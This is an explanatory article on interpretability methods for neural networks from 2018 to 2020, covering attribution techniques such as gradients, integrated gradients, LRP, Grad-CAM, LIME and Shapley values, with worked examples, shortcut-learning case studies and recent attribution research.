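# Early methods for interpreting large neural networks, 2018 to 2020, and what they achieved

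## Why large networks could not be read directly, and what would count as explaining them

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network computes and why it gives the answers it does. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on numbers set by an automatic training procedure. Between 2018 and 2020, the image and language networks that researchers cared most about had from several million to 175 billion of these numbers. Their builders could look up every number but still could not say how a network told a cat from a dog. So researchers tried indirect methods. They scored the parts of an input by importance, traced predictions back to training examples, trained small classifiers on a network's internal states, matched individual neurons to concepts, and altered the network's internals to see how its output changed.

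*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a case that shows why people wanted to explain models. A model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because asthmatics received more aggressive treatment and more of them survived. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that produced the pattern. Testing the model's accuracy on similar records would not have caught the problem, since those records contain the same pattern.

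### A network small enough to read

A small network could rate film reviews from two inputs, the number of praising words and the number of insulting words. The inputs feed a middle layer of two neurons, A and B, which feed one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero (a step called ReLU). Neuron A multiplies praise by 1 and insults by −2. Neuron B multiplies praise by −1 and insults by 1. The output is 2 × A − 3 × B, and a positive output means a favorable review.

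A review with three praising words and one insult gives A = 3 − 2 = 1. For B, the sum is −3 + 1 = −2, which becomes 0. The output is 2, so the review counts as favorable.

The six multipliers are the network's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every review. The values 1 and 0 are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. Together they form the vector (1, 0), the middle layer's representation of this review. A layer is a group of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and a neuron is one coordinate of the layer's representation. In an image model, a neuron means a channel, which is one set of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture.

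The gradient is how fast the output changes when an input or internal value changes slightly. If the praise count rises from 3 to 3.1, the output rises from 2 to 2.2, so the gradient for praise is 2. For insults it is −4. These gradients hold only for reviews close to this one. With four insults, A drops to 0, B rises to 1, the output becomes −3, and the gradient for insults becomes −3. Training applies the same calculus to the weights. It starts from random values and, over many examples, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

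Neuron A is active when praise is more than double the insults, and neuron B is active when insults outnumber praise. This network is easy to read because it has only six weights, its inputs have names, and each neuron happens to do one job.

### The models of the period

Five models recur in the research of these years.

| Model | Maker and date | Training task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Google, 2014 | Sort photographs into 1,000 categories | about 7 million |
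| ELMo | Allen Institute for AI, February 2018 | Predict the next word, reading forwards and backwards | about 94 million |
| BERT | Google, October 2018 | Fill in hidden words | 110 million or 340 million |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | Predict the next word | 1.5 billion in the largest version |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | Predict the next word | 175 billion in the largest version |

ELMo is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, carrying a state from each word to the next. BERT and the GPT models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each word, or piece of a word, and updates all the vectors in every layer. In each layer, attention heads mix information between words according to attention weights, and a small network then transforms each word's vector separately. Each layer adds its results to the existing vectors, and the model computes its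 prediction from the final ones.

All five are obsolete by late 2026, but such systems are still hard to understand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that we do not understand how neural networks work.

### Why the list of parameters explains nothing

A printout of every parameter and operation in a network is as complete as an explanation can be, but it is not interpretable. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) calls a description more complete when it lets people anticipate the network's behavior in more situations, and interpretable when it is simple enough for a person to follow and uses terms that mean something to that person. ResNet, a popular image classifier of the time, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single image. A person doing one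 operation a second, without sleep, would need more than three hundred years to check one classification.

Large networks are hard to read partly because of their size, but also because information can be spread across several neurons. Suppose training had produced a different middle layer for the film reviews, in which neuron A adds the praise and insult counts and neuron B subtracts the insult count from the praise count. The same review now gives 4 and 2. Neither count can be recovered from one neuron alone, but half the sum of the two outputs is 3, the praise count, and half their difference is 1, the insult count.

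Large networks spread information in this way over many neurons, and a single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Language models have the same problem. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which each neuron of a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

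The numbers in the printout also have no labels showing what they represent. Belinkov and Glass (2019) point out in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that older language software was easier to interpret. Its engineers chose the inputs (word classes, syntactic categories, semantic relations), so one could at least in theory look up how much importance the system gave to each. A network that goes straight from text to prediction has no such named properties inside it.

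Researchers disagreed about whether better tools could fix this. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubted that they could. People understand the fewer than 100 lines of code that define a network that can learn to recognize objects. The trained weights are harder to understand because most of what they contain comes from the world, which is full of particulars. No general principle predicts, for example, that balloons are rubber or foil, or that children and clowns tend to hold them. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Lillicrap and Kording added that image classifiers are hard to compress below roughly 100,000 parameters, and that the compressed versions are no easier to read. They left open the possibility that somebody might find a usable description.

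Olah and colleagues took the opposite view, because in their experience most neurons, or combinations of neurons, can be understood after enough study, and the weights between them then become meaningful too. Distill, the online journal that published their work, put InceptionV1 at around 10,000 neurons and judged that a group could go through them one by one. The two positions are closer than they look, since Lillicrap and Kording wanted a short account of the whole network, while Olah and colleagues would accept a very long one made of readable parts. Length still matters, though, because later models are much larger. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* puts GPT-2 at about 307,000 neurons, and GPT-3 has far more.

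### What researchers wanted to know

"Explain the network" turned out to cover several requests. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish explaining how a network processes an input, which resembles following a program as it runs, from explaining what its representations contain, which resembles describing the program's data structures. The methods of the period divide more finely than that. Suppose a language model rates a review as favorable. One could ask:

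- Which words of the review mattered to the rating? The answer is an attribution, a score for each part of the input.
- Which training examples mattered? Perhaps a handful of similar reviews pushed the model toward this answer.
- What information does a given layer hold? Its representation of a verb might reveal the verb's tense, for example.
- What does a given component do, across many inputs? The component might be a neuron or an attention head.
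- Does the model use the information or the component in producing its output?

Finding information in a layer does not show that the model uses it, though the two are easily confused. Belinkov and Glass give an example from machine translation. Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on a translation model's internal encoding of sentences, and it identified the tense correctly about 90% of the time. The translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. The eleven-point gap is a rough guide, since one figure scores a classifier's guesses and the other scores finished translations, but it suggests that some of what the encoding held never reached the output.

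### A word without a definition

Many papers of the time skipped these distinctions and just called a model or a method interpretable. Lipton argued that either everyone shared a definition of the word that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested that it was ill-defined.

Lipton found that people used "interpretability" for two broad ideas. Transparency concerns how the model works: whether a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether the training procedure is well understood. Post-hoc explanation gives useful information about a finished model, such as a picture or a list of similar cases, often without showing the mechanism. A deep enough decision tree, or a linear model with thousands of inputs, is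 harder to follow than a compact neural network, though researchers commonly called trees and linear models interpretable and neural networks opaque. Lipton also warned that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce explanations that sound right but mislead. He compared this with admissions officers who credit "leadership" for decisions based on race or gender.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) were as concerned about the lack of a test for interpretability as about the lack of a definition. Researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable and optimized within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches rest on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it." They proposed three kinds of evaluation. In the most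 demanding, experts use the explanations in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a less demanding kind, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. The least demanding uses no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few inputs a model relies on. They thought this kind was most appropriate once human experiments had validated the stand-in.

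The complaints continued. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that several methods had since turned out to have technical faults, many of which researchers had repaired, and it asks which research practices had let the faults arise.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The distinction that proved most useful for judging the methods is between plausible and faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew it from earlier work and insisted on it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A system trained on human-written reasons will tend to produce plausible explanations of a model's decisions, but nothing in that training ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction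 that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg's other example shows a problem with the evaluations that Doshi-Velez and Kim ranked highest. A hypothetical tool claims to highlight the words behind a model's answer, but it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions with the tool than without it, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer. Better performance shows that an explanation is useful, which may be all a hospital wants, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude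 that tests of faithfulness should not include human judgments of an explanation's quality. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness relied on three assumptions, none of which they fully endorsed. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that gives different explanations for models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. This is doubtful because, as Barez and colleagues point out, models with identical behavior can carry out radically different computations, and a faithful method should then explain them differently. Another assumption is that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations.

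The last assumption is that the parts of an input contribute independently, which justifies deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the prediction changes. This assumption fails even in the first film-review network above, where three praising words add 6 points to an empty review but only 5 to a review that already contains an insult.

Because these assumptions are so shaky, a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unavoidable, since an explanation simplifies and so must lose something. They asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of treating it as all or nothing. A method might be faithful enough for one model, task or group of similar inputs, but useless elsewhere. They left it to others to develop the measure.

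### Separate communities

The people working on these questions did not form one field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that computer vision set the agenda in machine learning. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. In vision, interpretability mostly meant using gradients to highlight the pixels that mattered.

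Language researchers sometimes borrowed those techniques, but they concentrated on attention, individual neurons and the linguistic information in a network's internal states. They met at BlackboxNLP, a workshop first held in October 2018. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reports 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups for that first meeting. It also lists four names then in use for the technique of training a classifier on a network's representations: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding. In July 2020, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick, 2020) still described the work on language as "lacking a common framework and methodology".

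The Distill group, led by Chris Olah and mostly at OpenAI, came from computer vision and distrusted explanations that highlighted pixels in an image. They studied neurons and the circuits that connect them, and Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from the pixel methods. When members of the group turned to language models in 2021, the BlackboxNLP researchers had already been studying them for years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers often reinvented existing methods and repeated old arguments, including the one over whether a correlation between a neuron and a concept is any evidence of what the network does.

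## Scoring the parts of an input: gradients, removal and Shapley values

Attribution methods, which include the pixel-highlighting methods that the Distill group distrusted, score the pixels or words of an input by how much they contributed to one prediction. Researchers compute the scores either from gradients, which takes little more computation than running the network once, or by removing parts of the input and running the network again. "Contributed" can mean several things, and the methods disagree even on examples small enough to work out by hand.

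### Gradients, and gradients times the input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the plain gradient map to a large image classifier. They began with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model, a pixel with a large weight matters a lot. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image x a linear function approximates it:

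S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + w · d, where w = ∂S/∂x

S is the network's score for a class, before the network converts its scores to probabilities. d is the small change to the image, and w holds the gradients, one for each color value of each pixel. For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute gradient among its red, green and blue values. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces the whole map in one backward pass.

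These maps carry some information about where objects are. In a 2013 competition, Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on category labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was also trained on marked object positions.

A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model this is exactly the amount that pixel i adds to the score. It also works for the first film-review network above. With three praising words and one insult, the gradients are 2 and −4, so praise scores 3 × 2 = 6 and insults score 1 × −4 = −4. The scores add up to the network's output, 2.

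*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes side effects of the multiplication on photographs. The maps look sharper, but an edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even where the gradients have none. A pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, so if 0 stands for black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognizes the ball.

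Text needs one more step. A language model turns each word into a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the gradient has one value for each of them. To get a single score per word, researchers usually take the dot product of the two:

score(word) = Σ over d of e_d × ∂f/∂e_d

If a word's vector is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is their dot product, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This estimates how much the output would fall if zeros replaced the word's vector. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) used the score as a shortcut for deleting each word in turn, and reported that it picked the same words for removal. Some researchers instead use the length of the gradient vector (about 0.32 here), which has no sign and so cannot separate words that support the prediction from words that count against it.

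### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient describes small changes only, and this can make it miss an important input altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient times the input. Yet only the input could have moved the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this problem saturation. In an image classifier, it might happen when a picture contains so much evidence of a dog that slightly more or less makes no difference to the output.

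Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, compares the input x with a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the one-input network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

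The scores from integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

They chose the method by setting out requirements it had to meet, because they saw no reliable way to test attributions by experiment. If someone alters the highest-scoring pixels and the prediction doesn't change, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. One requirement, sensitivity, rules out the failure above. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Another, implementation invariance,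 means that any two networks that give the same output for every input must get identical attributions.

Implementation invariance rules out layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another popular method of the time. LRP starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σ over j of (zᵢⱼ / Σ over i of zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributes to neuron j, and Rⱼ is the relevance j has received. In the film-review example, neuron A receives all of the output, 2. Its total of 1 came from +3 for praise and −2 for insults, so praise gets 3 × 2 = 6 and insults get −2 × 2 = −4. These match the gradient times the input, as expected in a ReLU network without constant terms. In other networks, and under other versions of the rule, the results differ. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that produce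 identical outputs but receive different attributions from LRP.

Whether this counts against LRP depends on what the attribution should explain. If it should explain how the output depends on the input, the model's inner workings are irrelevant. But Barez and colleagues point out that models with identical behavior can produce that behavior in different ways. If a faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, a method that must ignore the implementation cannot distinguish those models.

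### Why the baseline matters

For the one-input network at an input of 2, integrated gradients gives a score of 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, where the output is already 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1. All three scores are correct, because each measures the difference between the output at 2 and the output at the chosen baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero and no recognizable content, such as a black image. The second condition is needed because a picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change can also score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly describe the microscope. Random noise meets both conditions equally well, but they preferred black partly for visual reasons, because it can produce cleaner pictures of edges.

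A black baseline also brings back the black ball problem, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is 0 for every black pixel. With a white baseline, the ball's pixels could get high scores, but the white background would get a score of 0.

For text, they used a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no word. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

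### Smoother and sharper maps

Plain gradient maps of photographs look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the speckles might be a true picture of what the network does, but they suspected that the gradient changes sharply over tiny distances. They moved from one image to another that looked the same to a person, and a single pixel's gradients changed considerably on the way. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image many times and averages the maps:

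SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ of M(x + noise), over n random samples

M is the map from any gradient method. Noise of 10–20% of the image's range of values gave the best-looking results, and using more than 50 samples changed little. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists saturation among the problems that SmoothGrad was meant to solve. SmoothGrad can help with saturation only if the noise reaches the sloping part of the function, and in the one-input network at x = 2, noise of a few tenths almost never does. The noise can also push pixel values outside the range of real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces up to about 12.6% of what SmoothGrad's maps contain to these out-of-range samples.

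Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, produces sharper maps by changing the backward pass. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU wherever the neuron is active. Guided backpropagation adds a condition:

pass back g if the neuron is active and g > 0; otherwise pass back 0

Here g is the gradient arriving from the layer above. The rule removes everything that would lower the score, so the result is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. In the film-review network, a review with three praising words and four insults activates only neuron B, which pushes the output down to −3. The gradient arriving at B is −3, so the rule discards it, and both inputs get a score of 0 even though the network rates the review as clearly unfavorable.

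Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, noticed another weakness. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for "dog" as for "cat". Their own method, Grad-CAM, works on the last convolutional layer, the last one that still keeps track of positions in the image. Each channel k of that layer is a coarse grid of activations, Aₖ, often 14 by 14. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score y over each grid, uses the average as the channel's weight, and adds up the weighted grids:

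αₖ = average over positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

map = ReLU(Σ over k of αₖ × Aₖ)

Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the map shows 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Where they are 0 and 5, the sum is −1, which the map shows as 0. The program then enlarges the coarse map and lays it over the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail, and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

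Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated Grad-CAM quantitatively when they introduced it, although Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, writes that nobody did this for any of these methods. The claim is true of SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye on 200 images. To test Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the result with each method's map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, so even Grad-CAM's ranking of the patches had little in common with the effect of covering them.

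In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM's maps for "dog" and "cat" still marked the right animals, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the network now gave both animals a probability of practically zero, so a clear map for a class is little evidence that the network will predict that class. Researchers soon developed harsher tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, and the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed.

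### Removing parts of the input

Covering patches is a method in its own right, called occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image to see which of them mattered for the classification. The equivalent for text is to leave out one word at a time:

score(word i) = f(full text) − f(text without word i)

The method needs no access to gradients, only one run of the model for every part it removes. Its weakness appears when parts work together. Suppose a model gives these positive-sentiment scores:

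| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| neither word | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

Removing "not" from "not good" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so "not" gets −0.8. Removing "good" raises it from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" gets −0.3. These add up to −1.1, although the phrase scores only 0.4 less than an empty text. The totals differ because each word's score includes the full effect of combining the two words, so the sum counts that effect twice.

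LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016 in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, removes several parts at once. It takes the following steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of similar color.
2. Create many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing, and run the model on all of them.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
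4. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which parts are present, and keep it short. Its coefficients are the scores.

LIME chooses a simple model g to minimize Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² plus a penalty for complexity, where f is the model being explained, each z is an altered copy of the input, and π(z) is its closeness to the original.

With equal weights on the four texts above and no penalty, the best linear model is 0.675 − 0.45 × "not" + 0.05 × "good", where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its predictions are off by 0.175 on all four texts. For "not good", it predicts 0.275, but the real score is 0.1. These errors remain because a linear model adds the words' separate effects, so it cannot express that "not" reverses "good".

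The coefficients also depend on how "close" is defined. If the empty text gets almost no weight compared with the others, they move toward the leave-one-out scores of −0.8 and −0.3. Two people who use LIME with different settings can therefore disagree about whether "good" helped or hurt. Sundararajan and colleagues add that LIME may miss saturated features, because the altered copies may not leave the flat region.

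### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, it adds the parts of the input one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders:

| Order | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
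| "not" first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good" first | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | 0.05 |

The values add up to −0.4, exactly the difference between "not good" and the empty text. The general formula for part i among n parts is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the model's output when only those parts are present.

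Separately, "not" changes the score by −0.1 and "good" changes it by +0.4. Combining them adds another −0.7, which the Shapley value splits evenly, −0.35 to each word. "Good" therefore gets only +0.05, although it raises the score by 0.4 without "not" and lowers it by 0.3 with it. The split is fair, but someone who sees only the result might think the model hardly reacts to "good".

Integrated gradients also produces scores that add up, but it can divide the total differently from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first number is always the smaller one along the straight path from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1, while the Shapley value gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one result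 over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of parts grows. Two words have 4 subsets, 20 words have about a million, and the 10,000 pixels of a 100-by-100 image have more than 10³⁰⁰⁰. Randomly sampled orders can give an estimate, but a single order for that image still takes 10,000 runs of the network. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a set of methods that make the estimate with less computation. One version fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, as LIME does, but weights the copies so that the model's coefficients approximate Shapley values. Users also reduce the number of parts by grouping pixels into patches or words into phrases, and the scores then depend on the grouping.

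Removal also creates unnatural inputs, a problem that more computing power does not solve. A photograph with a gray square in it, or a review that consists of the word "not", may be unlike anything in the training data. The model's output may then reflect how it handles strange inputs instead of what the missing part contributed. Filling the gap with material from other examples makes each piece realistic, but the combination can be absurd. Integrated gradients has the same problem, because its path runs through dimmed photographs or, for text, through vectors that do not correspond to any word.

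### What researchers discovered with attribution

The best-known success concerns photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarizes small patches of an image statistically. They recognized horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

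LRP maps showed that the two models classified the horse pictures differently. Relevance lay on the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector model it was often concentrated in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag. The people who set up the benchmark had not noticed the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the map by editing pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognized the horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. The map suggested what to edit, but the evidence that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag comes from the edits. Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse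 that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

The neural network also used a shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 categories. They found it with SpRAy, a program that groups maps with similar patterns. In one group for "aeroplane", the relevance was at the edges of the picture. The network needed square images, so a program had filled the margins beforehand by repeating the border pixels. For airplanes this usually produced plain blue stripes, which the network had learned to use. Changing how the margins were filled strongly affected its output.

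Medical images have similar problems. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to train and test networks that detect pneumonia. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did. They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A network trained on images from both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same sources, where ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861. The network scored 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

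Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heatmaps suggested that it relied partly on the corners of the image, where technicians place metal markers to show left and right. The maps helped explain a failure that testing at another hospital had already exposed.

Developers could sometimes act on what they found. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each, but it reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. Sundararajan and colleagues found a design error in a chemistry network because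 integrated gradients gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbors. They also found that a model that classified questions used the name "charles" as a signal for a yes-or-no answer.

In all these cases, a person could recognize the problem once the map highlighted it. Feng and colleagues instead used attribution to reveal behavior that made no sense to people. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest importance as long as the model's prediction stays the same, which one would expect to leave the essential words.

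They tried it on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They shortened only the question or the second sentence. This left an average of 2.3 words in each kind of question and 1.5 in the sentences. One question asked what Tesla had spent Astor's money on. The model answered correctly with 78% confidence, and it gave the same answer with 91% confidence when only the word "did" remained.

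People struggled to answer from the remaining words alone. With 200 examples per task, human scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on the paragraph questions and from 76.1% to 40.6% on the picture questions. For the sentence pairs, the drop ranged from 3 to 49 points, depending on the correct answer. Feng and colleagues also asked people to choose between the remaining words and an equally short random selection from the same text, and people preferred each about half the time.

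Importance scores also changed abruptly as words were deleted. In one question, deleting a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. The words plainly did not contribute separate amounts to a total, although a heatmap suggests that they do.

Feng and colleagues mainly blamed the models, which remain confident on inputs that contain no useful information. They trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced texts. Accuracy on normal texts stayed within a percentage point of its earlier level, and the average length of a reduced question about a paragraph rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The further training helped, but it also confirmed how much removal scores depend on a model's behavior on unnatural inputs, which ordinary training does little to control.

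### Attribution for language models in 2025 and 2026

The methods above mostly explained a single label. A current language model writes long answers to long prompts, so researchers must first choose a number to explain, such as the probability of the whole answer or the model's preference for one next word over another. Researchers still use integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP as starting points and standards of comparison, and newer work tries to fix their known weaknesses.

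Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion. To score a token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt, they compare the probability of the model's answer given the full prompt with its average probability over everything that could have stood in that token's place:

score = log [P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with this token unknown)]

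The average gives more weight to replacements to which the model assigns a higher probability in that position, so nonsensical prompts have little effect. If the answer has a probability of 0.3 with the actual token and 0.003 on average, the score is log 100, or about 4.6. Shilpika and colleagues tried this on eight models but only seven prompts. They say the score describes the probabilities of texts and isn't meant to explain the model's decision process.

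Other researchers attribute outputs to components inside the model, such as attention heads and neurons, to learn how it produced an answer. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off that closely resembles the earlier one. Replacing a component's activation and observing the output gives direct evidence, but it takes a separate run for each component. Gradients score all components at once but can miss important ones. A third approach trains adjustable switches to find which components a task needs, but it has tended to be unstable and hard to tune.

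The baseline has also changed. Instead of a black image or a vector of zeros, these researchers use a second prompt that differs from the first in some detail and calls for a different answer. For a component with activation h, the gradient-times-input score becomes

score = (h on the first prompt − h on the second prompt) × gradient

and integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path between the two. At least both ends of the comparison are now natural inputs.

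Arora and colleagues' own method learns a ranking of components. At each training step, it picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-ranked components unchanged, and shifts the others toward their activations on the second prompt. It then adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. A public benchmark with models of up to 8 billion parameters measures how much of a model's preference for the original answer survives as components are replaced. The method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best entry. Scores can exceed 1 because replacing components that opposed the answer strengthens the preference. Arora and colleagues criticize the measure for this and for giving most of its weight to large sets of components, so they also report one that rewards small sets.

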